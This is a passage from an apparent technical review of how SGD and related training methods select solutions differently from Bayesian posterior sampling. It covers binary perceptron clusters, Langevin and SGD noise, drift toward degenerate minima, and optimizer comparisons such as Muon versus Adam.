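where $\gamma$ controls the size of the neighborhood. The gradient of $F$ is $\gamma(\langle w'\rangle - w)$, where $\langle w'\rangle$ is the mean of the nearby settings, weighted as in the integral. The algorithm estimates this mean with a short run of Langevin dynamics, then moves $w$ towards it. At a quadratic minimum with curvature $h$ in one dimension, $F$ contains the term $-\tfrac12\ln(h+\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 1$, a minimum of curvature 1 therefore scores about 2 higher than one of curvature 100 with the same loss.

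Algorithms can also reach dense regions without an explicit term for local entropy. Belief propagation, for example, repeatedly updates estimates of how likely each weight is to be +1. One version uses these estimates to fix the weights one after another, and *Understanding the computational difficulty of a binary-weight perceptron* (2019) finds that it moves steadily towards the dense region.

### Margins and loss functions

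Requiring every stability to exceed a positive margin also selects clustered solutions. If a pattern has a stability of 0.4, flipping a random 1% of the weights shifts that stability by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the pattern becomes misclassified about 2% of the time. Flipping only 0.25% of the weights misclassifies it about once in 30,000 times. A pattern with a stability near zero becomes misclassified about half the time in either case. Solutions with a positive margin are exponentially rarer than typical ones, but Malatesta reports that exponentially many other solutions always surround them. At moderate densities, solutions with large enough margins belong to clusters that extend over long distances.

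A loss function can have a similar effect. A loss that counts errors is zero for every solution. The cross-entropy loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\Delta})$, is 0.69 for a pattern with a stability of 0 and 0.31 for one with a stability of 1, so minimizing it keeps increasing stabilities after every label is correct. In *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) calculated the local entropy around minima of this loss in a perceptron with continuous weights. Their prediction closely matched the solutions that SGD found in networks with 1,000 weights.

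The clusters break up before the last solutions disappear. These are the main densities for the standard binary perceptron:

| Pattern density | What changes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | An efficient algorithm finds solutions up to this density | Proof |
| 0.729 | The widest cluster begins to break up | Replica method |
| 0.748 | Empty gaps separate the solutions with the largest margins from one another | Replica method |
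| 0.833 | Solutions disappear | Proof, under numerical conditions |

Malatesta notes that no known algorithm finds solutions beyond the first of the two replica thresholds. The thresholds are so close together that it is hard to tell which one limits the algorithms. Their exact values also depend on using the largest-margin solutions in place of those with the highest local entropy.

### What researchers have proved about algorithms

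The account requires proof that the clusters exist and that algorithms cannot find isolated solutions. Abbe, Li and Sly proved in 2021 that clusters exist at low densities, where a cluster spans nearly the whole space of weights and an efficient algorithm can find it. According to *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (2025), they also proved, under some technical assumptions, that smaller clusters exist at all densities up to capacity.

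Gong and colleagues address the second part for "stable" algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the training patterns do. They prove that such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842 in large networks. They also prove that a stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one.

The proof compares two slightly different training sets. If a stable algorithm reliably found isolated solutions, its output would barely change between the two sets, so each set would need exactly one solution near that output. But Gong and colleagues show that, after the patterns change, there cannot reliably be exactly one solution close to the old solution.

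The first theorem doesn't rule out a stable algorithm that finds isolated solutions some of the time. Gong and colleagues also haven't shown that every successful algorithm is stable. An algorithm that Kim and Roche introduced in 1998, which provably works at densities below 0.005, is known to be stable. Gong and colleagues expect that the newer algorithm, which works at densities up to 0.1, is stable too.

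### Paths of solutions and fair sampling

Recent work tries to identify accessible solutions more directly. Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, counts chains of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron, in which each solution differs from the next in only a tiny fraction of its weights. Such chains exist only below a critical density, which is well below the density at which solutions disappear:

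| Allowed range $\kappa$ | Chains exist up to | Solutions exist up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.82 |
| 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.92 |

Solutions in a chain have few patterns close to the limits $\pm\kappa$, so small changes rarely break a constraint. Barbier argues that local algorithms can train the network where chains exist but not elsewhere. The calculation uses approximations from statistical physics, so the predicted critical densities are unproven.

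Straziota, Baldassi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative diffusion for perceptron problems*, study which distributions over solutions an algorithm can sample. Their sampler starts with no information about the weights and gradually builds up a noisy signal about one solution. At each step, it estimates the average of the weights consistent with the signal so far. For the uniform distribution over binary solutions, the calculation has a second, higher peak at the exact solution, separated from the peak the algorithm follows, so the sampler fails at every density.

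The sampler succeeds if each solution is weighted by a power of the product of its margins, $\prod_\mu (\Delta^\mu)^{1/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature. This gives almost no weight to solutions with a near-zero margin on any pattern. Straziota and colleagues predict that the sampler works up to a density of about 0.65. So an algorithm can sample solutions in a controlled way, but only from a distribution that differs from the posterior under a uniform prior.

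### Continuous weights and deeper networks

Isolation depends strongly on restricting the weights to two values. If the weights are continuous and the weight vector has a fixed length, the solutions of a perceptron form a single convex region. Baldassi and colleagues made this problem non-convex by allowing slightly negative stabilities. Typical solutions still had a nonzero volume of other solutions at any small distance. Wide, flat clusters also existed and broke up at a critical density, but in simulations SGD and other algorithms kept finding solutions above that density, apparently up to capacity. The breakup of the clusters therefore predicts when training fails for binary weights but not for continuous ones.

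In *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (2025), Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues studied a network with 1,000 continuous weights and 50 hidden ReLU units. They first used a density of 1.8, close to the highest at which gradient descent could fit the random labels. The solutions gradient descent found lay on "spikes" of the low-loss region. Straight lines between these solutions passed through areas of high loss, but curved paths of low loss connected them.

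Zambon and colleagues then took five of these solutions and gradually pulled them together, as in replicated training. Different runs ended close to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with about 0.6 between the original solutions. Sampling at a higher temperature, which allows some training errors, never came near this central region. They infer that this region has little volume, even though replicated training reaches it easily.

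At a density of 0.2, with five weights per pattern, their sampler no longer got trapped, and the barriers on straight lines disappeared at low temperatures. Many deep networks also have far more weights than training examples, so isolated solutions may not hinder them. However, having many weights does not by itself prevent solutions from being isolated, because typical solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated even at very low densities.

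The binary perceptron shows that the total volume of a type of solution need not predict whether an algorithm reaches it. Isolated solutions hold almost all the prior mass, but successful algorithms end in clusters that hold a negligible share. Each cluster is larger than an isolated solution, but there are too few clusters for their total mass to match that of the isolated solutions.

The difference can affect generalization too. When another perceptron supplies the labels, so that there is a rule to learn, Malatesta reports that solutions with high local entropy generalize better than typical ones. This agrees with Pakman and colleagues' experiment on binary image classifiers, where gradient training found solutions that generalized better than typical ones, and with Peleg and Hein's, where SGD improved networks found by guess and check. Neither experiment measured local entropy, so neither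 shows that dense clusters were the reason. Baldassi and colleagues expect the differences between binary and continuous weights to matter less in deep networks, but say that this needs further analysis.

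## Why gradient training departs from posterior sampling

In the binary perceptron, the solutions that algorithms find differ from those that hold most of the prior mass. The same mismatch can occur with continuous weights, because the probability that gradient descent without noise reaches a basin depends on the prior mass of that basin's region of attraction.

Suppose a single weight starts at a uniformly random point on a line of length 10, and two basins fit the data equally well:

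| Basin | Width | Length of region of attraction | Chosen by guess and check | Chosen by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 8 | 9% | 80% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 91% | 20% |

In Scherlis and Belrose's terms, the volume ratio favors B by a factor of 10, but the density ratio favors A by a factor of 40, because training raises the average probability density 80-fold in A and only 2-fold in B. Even their weaker hypothesis, that the volume ratio matters more, therefore fails here. It may still hold in large networks, where volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, but the definitions of the two regions do not guarantee it.

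### How gradient descent narrows the spread of weights

Gradient descent also distributes weights differently within a basin. Take a quadratic basin with curvature $h_j$ along direction $j$, and train many networks from random starting points. With very small steps, each weight shrinks exponentially:

$$w_j(t) = e^{-h_j t}\,w_j(0).$$

The spread along a direction therefore falls at a rate set by its curvature. In the posterior, the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{nh_j}$. With 10,000 examples, curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and an initial standard deviation of 1, the two compare as follows:

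| Distribution | Spread along the steep direction | Spread along the flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Gradient descent at $t = 4.6$ | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Gradient descent at $t = 230$ | $10^{-100}$ | 0.1 |

No stopping time matches the posterior in both directions. *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) describes the result as a collapse into "filaments" that can be orders of magnitude narrower than the posterior in some directions.

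They measure the departure through a standard inequality. If $q$ is the distribution of the weights at some point in training and $H(q)$ is its entropy, then

$$\ln p(D) \ge \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln p(w)\,p(D \mid w)\right] + H(q),$$

and the gap between the two sides is the relative entropy from $q$ to the posterior. Training improves the fit but usually reduces the entropy. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the entropy by the average of $\sum_j \ln(1 - \eta h_j)$. Stopping early can therefore leave $q$ closer to the posterior than training to convergence would.

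Maclaurin and colleagues tested whether the right-hand side could replace a validation set. On a house-price data set, the right-hand side peaked at about the same training step as held-out performance. It was less reliable for choosing the size of a digit classifier, where it fell beyond 30 hidden units even though test likelihood kept improving up to 300.

### Langevin dynamics and slow crossings

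Adding the right noise removes the dependence on the starting point, given enough time. Let $U(w) = nL_n(w) - \ln p(w)$, so that the posterior is proportional to $e^{-U}$. Langevin dynamics follows

$$dw = -\nabla U(w)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW,$$

where $dW$ is random noise of equal strength in every direction. The density $q$ of the weights then changes according to the Fokker–Planck equation,

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\left(q\,\nabla U + \nabla q\right).$$

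The first term describes movement downhill and the second, spreading due to noise. If $q$ is proportional to $e^{-U}$, then $\nabla q = -q\,\nabla U$, so the two terms cancel everywhere and the density stops changing. The posterior is therefore the stationary distribution.

Reaching the long-run distribution can take far too long. The typical time to cross between basins grows exponentially with the height of the barrier in $U$, which is about $n$ times the barrier in mean loss. With 50,000 examples, a barrier of 0.001 in mean loss multiplies the crossing time by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and a barrier of 0.01 multiplies it by about $10^{217}$. A short run can therefore sample well within a basin, while the initial weights still determine which basin it samples. In the one-dimensional example, with a high barrier between the basins, about 80% of short runs would be in A, although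 A's long-run share is 9%.

Scherlis and Belrose regard Langevin dynamics as a correct way to sample from the posterior in principle, but one that needs unrealistically long runs. A curved path of low loss can connect two solutions without a barrier, but crossing between them may still be slow if the path is narrow and the noise rarely moves the parameters onto it.

### The uneven noise of SGD

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out how the noise from small batches changes the stationary distribution around a single minimum. Let $\eta$ be a constant learning rate, $b$ the batch size, $H$ the Hessian and $C$ the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The weights settle into a Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

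$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{b}\,C.$$

If $H$ and $C$ have the same principal directions, with curvatures $h_j$ and noise variances $c_j$, the variance of the weights along direction $j$ is

$$\Sigma_j = \frac{\eta\,c_j}{2b\,h_j}.$$

When the noise is equally strong in all directions, this variance is proportional to the posterior variance, $1/(nh_j)$. SGD then samples a posterior at temperature $\eta c n/2b$, which rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. Cullen and colleagues use this approximation in their account of grokking.

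But the noise is often stronger in steeper directions. If it is proportional to the curvature, $h_j$ cancels, and the weights spread equally in every direction, however elongated the basin is. Suppose $c_j = h_j$ in the basin with curvatures of 1 and 0.01. The learning rate that Mandt and colleagues derive as the best match to the posterior then gives a standard deviation of 0.014 in both directions, which is slightly too wide in the steep direction and seven times too narrow in the flat one.

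They also prove that multiplying each gradient by the matrix $(2b/n)\,C^{-1}$ makes SGD sample the posterior exactly. This correction is impractical for a large network because the matrix has as many rows and columns as the network has weights.

Mandt and colleagues' analysis assumes small steps, Gaussian noise of constant covariance, and positive curvature in every direction. Overparameterized networks have flat directions, which violates the last assumption. Constant noise is also doubtful because, with squared error, every example's gradient is zero at an interpolating solution, so the noise disappears there. Mandt and colleagues add that their assumptions often fail during the early search for a minimum, so the theory cannot predict which basin SGD will reach.

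### Choosing a valley early in training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that measured the entropy of solutions) studied this early phase in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026). They trained a network on MNIST with SGD and switched to full-batch gradient descent at many points in the run. Full-batch descent has no noise, so it goes down into whichever valley the weights are in at the switch.

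Training runs branched from early points ended in solutions that misclassified different test images. Runs branched after a certain "freezing" time all misclassified nearly the same images. Freezing usually came no later than the first perfect training accuracy. Before freezing, branching later led to flatter solutions with lower test loss.

They repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, running each setting 20 times from the same initial weights. A higher ratio of learning rate to batch size delayed freezing and led to flatter, more varied solutions. Test accuracy varied little on this easy task. They measured flatness using the ten largest curvatures, and they acknowledge that part of the measured increase in flatness comes from rescaling between layers.

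In a model with two equally deep valleys and noise proportional to curvature, the noise is weaker in the flatter valley, so escape from it is much rarer. If the barrier is 5 times the noise level in the sharp valley and the flatter valley has half the curvature, the barrier is 10 times the noise level in the flatter valley. The flatter valley then gets more than 99% of the probability, compared with 59% under isotropic noise, where each valley's share is proportional to its width.

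At a fixed point in training, stronger noise weakens the preference for flatter valleys, which seems to contradict the experiments. Yang and colleagues explain that the barriers grow and the valleys flatten as training proceeds, so the preference becomes stronger. With more noise, the weights can keep moving between valleys until later in training, when the preference is stronger. The probability of ending in each valley depends on when this movement stops, so it generally differs from the posterior probability, even though both favor wide valleys.

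### Drift along the zero-loss set

Noise also matters where there are no barriers at all. Larsson studied Langevin dynamics on a connected set of zero-loss weights. An example with two weights has the loss

$$V(x, y) = x^{2j}y^{2k},$$

where $j$ and $k$ are positive whole numbers. The loss is zero on both axes. The weights follow $-\beta\nabla V$ plus isotropic noise, with $\beta$ so large that they stay close to these axes.

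Start on the $x$-axis, away from the origin. The noise keeps pushing $y$ slightly away from zero and the loss pulls it back. Since $y$ moves much faster than $x$, it settles into a distribution proportional to $e^{-\beta V}$ for the current $x$, and the average of $\beta V$ is $1/2k$ whatever the value of $x$. The force along the valley is $-\beta\,\partial V/\partial x = -2j\beta V/x$. Inserting the average gives

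$$dx \approx -\frac{j}{k}\,\frac{1}{x}\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB,$$

where $dB$ is one-dimensional noise. The weights drift towards the origin, and the pull becomes stronger as they approach it. This happens even though the loss is zero all along the axis, because the valley gets wider near the origin. Its width is proportional to $|x|^{-j/k}$, and the drift equals the slope of the logarithm of that width.

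What happens at the origin depends on the exponents:

- If $j = k$, the weights reach the origin and stay there. The learning coefficient is the same as elsewhere on the axes, but the multiplicity is higher.
- If $j > k$, the weights switch to the $y$-axis and keep moving along it. The learning coefficient there is $1/2j$, compared with $1/2k$ on the $x$-axis.

When $j = 2k$, the average time to reach the origin from $x = 1$ is half a unit. If the gradient noise has variance 2 in each direction, one unit is about $1/\eta^2$ training steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, reaching the origin therefore takes about 5,000 steps on average.

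Weight decay adds a second drift, which pulls the weights towards zero as far as the zero-loss set allows. On the $x$-axis, the total drift is $-(j/k)/x - \gamma x$, where $\gamma$ is the decay strength. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $j = 2k$, weight decay is the stronger drift only when $|x|$ exceeds about 14.

For general analytic losses, Larsson divides the zero-loss set into parts with the same learning coefficient and multiplicity and derives a candidate motion on each. The weights should move to increasingly degenerate parts until they reach the most degenerate one accessible without leaving the set. Larsson proves that the Dirichlet form, a mathematical description of the dynamics, converges on each part. No one has proved that the weights themselves follow the candidate motion in the limit, or that the motions on the separate parts join into a single process.

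The result also does not cover the uneven noise of SGD or non-analytic losses, which many ReLU networks have. It applies to small learning rates on a fixed training set, and nobody has rigorously connected it to Watanabe's theory, which describes what happens as the data set grows.

### When SGD sticks at degenerate points

SGD's uneven noise can stop this drift. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, an online post, reports experiments with one or two weights on data with noisy labels. In these models, the noise covariance near a minimum is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise vanishes in directions without curvature. Langevin noise, by contrast, has the same strength everywhere.

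In one two-dimensional landscape, a valley of minima led to a more degenerate point, and the loss had positive curvature across the valley. Noise pushed the weights off the valley floor, and away from the floor the loss sloped towards the degenerate point. The weights zigzagged to that point, roughly as the posterior would predict. In a second landscape, the loss was flat to second order across the valley as well as along it. SGD stopped almost as soon as it reached the valley, although no barrier separated it from the more degenerate point. The posterior concentrated on that point as data accumulated, while the SGD runs stayed spread out along the valley.

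When $j = k = 1$, the valley in Larsson's loss has positive curvature across it. Noise proportional to that curvature keeps the spread of $y$ constant along the valley, so the average drift is proportional to $-x$, rather than to $-1/x$ as with Langevin noise. As $x$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the Langevin drift becomes ten times as strong, while the SGD drift drops to a tenth of its strength. This fits the post's observation that SGD slows considerably near the most degenerate point.

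The experiments with one weight gave mixed results too. SGD escaped from a sharp minimum to a degenerate one if the learning rate was high enough. The sharpness of the first minimum mattered more than the height of the barrier, because a sharper minimum also produces more noise. When both minima were degenerate, no run escaped from the less degenerate one. These experiments show that SGD can differ qualitatively from the posterior, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in networks with millions of weights.

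### Slow diffusion in larger networks

*Almost Bayesian* models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where the weights have time to reach only part of the low-loss region. In ordinary diffusion, distance grows as the square root of time, so ten times as many steps take the weights about 3.2 times as far. In the paper's tests, ten times as many steps took a language model with 1 million parameters only about 2.1 times as far, and the image classifier ResNet18 only about 1% further. A language model with 33 million parameters came close to ordinary diffusion.

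Such slow movement makes it less plausible that ordinary training reaches the stationary distribution over all basins. The measurements are weaker evidence for the porous-material theory. The theory predicts that the spectral dimension is at most the learning coefficient $\lambda$, but the paper calculates this dimension from $\lambda$ and the observed growth of distance, so the prediction holds whenever the weights move no faster than in ordinary diffusion.

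A more direct test compared SGD with Langevin sampling, which approximates the posterior, in many small networks trained on a two-dimensional data set. SGD ended in one cluster of solutions more often than Langevin sampling did. The two distributions nearly agreed after an adjustment for how easily SGD moves through each region. However, the adjustment contains a length scale chosen to fit the SGD results, and the theory does not fully cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam. The agreement therefore supports a modified posterior for small networks trained with SGD. The need for the adjustment is evidence that SGD does not sample exactly from the original posterior.

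### Learning whatever lowers the loss soonest

Gradient training may also depart from posterior sampling because of the order in which a network learns. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that SGD searches greedily, adopting whatever lowers the loss soonest and then building on it, even if a simpler solution exists elsewhere. On this view, networks should combine several shallow mechanisms, or "circuits", instead of finding one elegant algorithm.

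Suppose one solution consists of two circuits, each of which requires 10 weights to take particular values and lowers the loss by itself. Another solution requires only 15 particular values but does not lower the loss until all of them are right. If every weight has 10 possible values, the second solution has $10^{5}$ times as much prior mass. Yet a random search that can find the two circuits one after the other needs about $2 \times 10^{10}$ guesses, compared with $10^{15}$ for the second solution. Gradient descent does not guess weights at random, but the example shows how learning in stages can make a solution with less prior mass easier to find.

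The post tested this idea on images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, either of which was enough to determine the label. The network learned to use both at similar rates. The second circuit still reduces the loss because the first is imperfect. If each circuit recognizes 90% of images and guesses among ten classes on the rest, its loss is about 0.23. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 1% of images, so combining them reduces the loss to 0.023.

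However, the posterior can also favor using both circuits. With 60,000 images, the lower loss in this calculation raises the log posterior by about 12,000. If a second circuit constrains about 100 directions, the post's rough estimate for each task, the added complexity lowers the log posterior by only about 550. The experiment is consistent with greedy learning but does not distinguish it from posterior sampling.

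In a second experiment, networks trained on modular addition formed several circuits, often two or three at nearly the same time. This is some evidence against purely greedy learning, which would more likely add them one by one.

### Learning rate and choice of optimizer

The posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate, batch size or optimizer. So if changing any of these changes which solutions training tends to find, at least one of the training procedures doesn't sample from the posterior.

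A high learning rate can prevent gradient descent from settling at a sharp minimum. Along a direction with curvature $h$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from a quadratic minimum by $1 - \eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the distance from the minimum grows at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle at a quadratic minimum with a curvature above 20, however much prior mass surrounds it.

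Learning rate can also affect which features a network learns, even without noise. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) analyzes a model that learns a weak feature shared across examples when the learning rate is large, but leaves the corresponding weights near their initial values when it is small. The effect appears during a first pass through the data in a fixed order, so random movement between minima cannot cause it.

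In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. Shampoo takes account of how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Starting from the same initial weights, the networks trained with Shampoo developed internal representations with fewer significant dimensions and forgot less of the earlier tasks. Pascanu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each optimizer, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

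The Muon optimizer adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update has similar strength in all its principal directions. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks trained with Muon learn all features at about the same time, whereas those trained with gradient descent learn simpler ones first. As a result, Muon-trained networks can miss structure that would generalize. The order of learning described by the low-hanging-fruit account may therefore depend on the optimizer.

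Different optimizers can find different solutions even at the same training loss. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that Muon's representations use more dimensions than Adam's at equal loss. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer and found that networks trained with Muon classified three-dimensional shapes better than those trained with Adam in all three architectures tested. Results on some other tasks were less conclusive.

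Flatness does not account for these differences. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) compares the sharpness of solutions, adjusted for the size of the weights:

| Learning rate | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.82 | 2.06 | 1.93 |
| Scheduled | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Muon found the flattest solutions with a fixed learning rate, but the sharpest with a schedule that changed the rate during training. Even so, a variant of Muon reached 94% validation accuracy, compared with 92% for SGD and Adam. At a fixed rate, sharpness was related to the gap between training and validation performance within each optimizer but did not predict differences between optimizers.

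Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the volume hypothesis could explain why adaptive optimizers such as Adam often generalize worse than SGD. An optimizer that moves more evenly through the space of functions would partly cancel the advantage simple functions get from their larger volume. The 2026 comparisons do not test this explanation, because they compare optimizers with one another, not with posterior samples.
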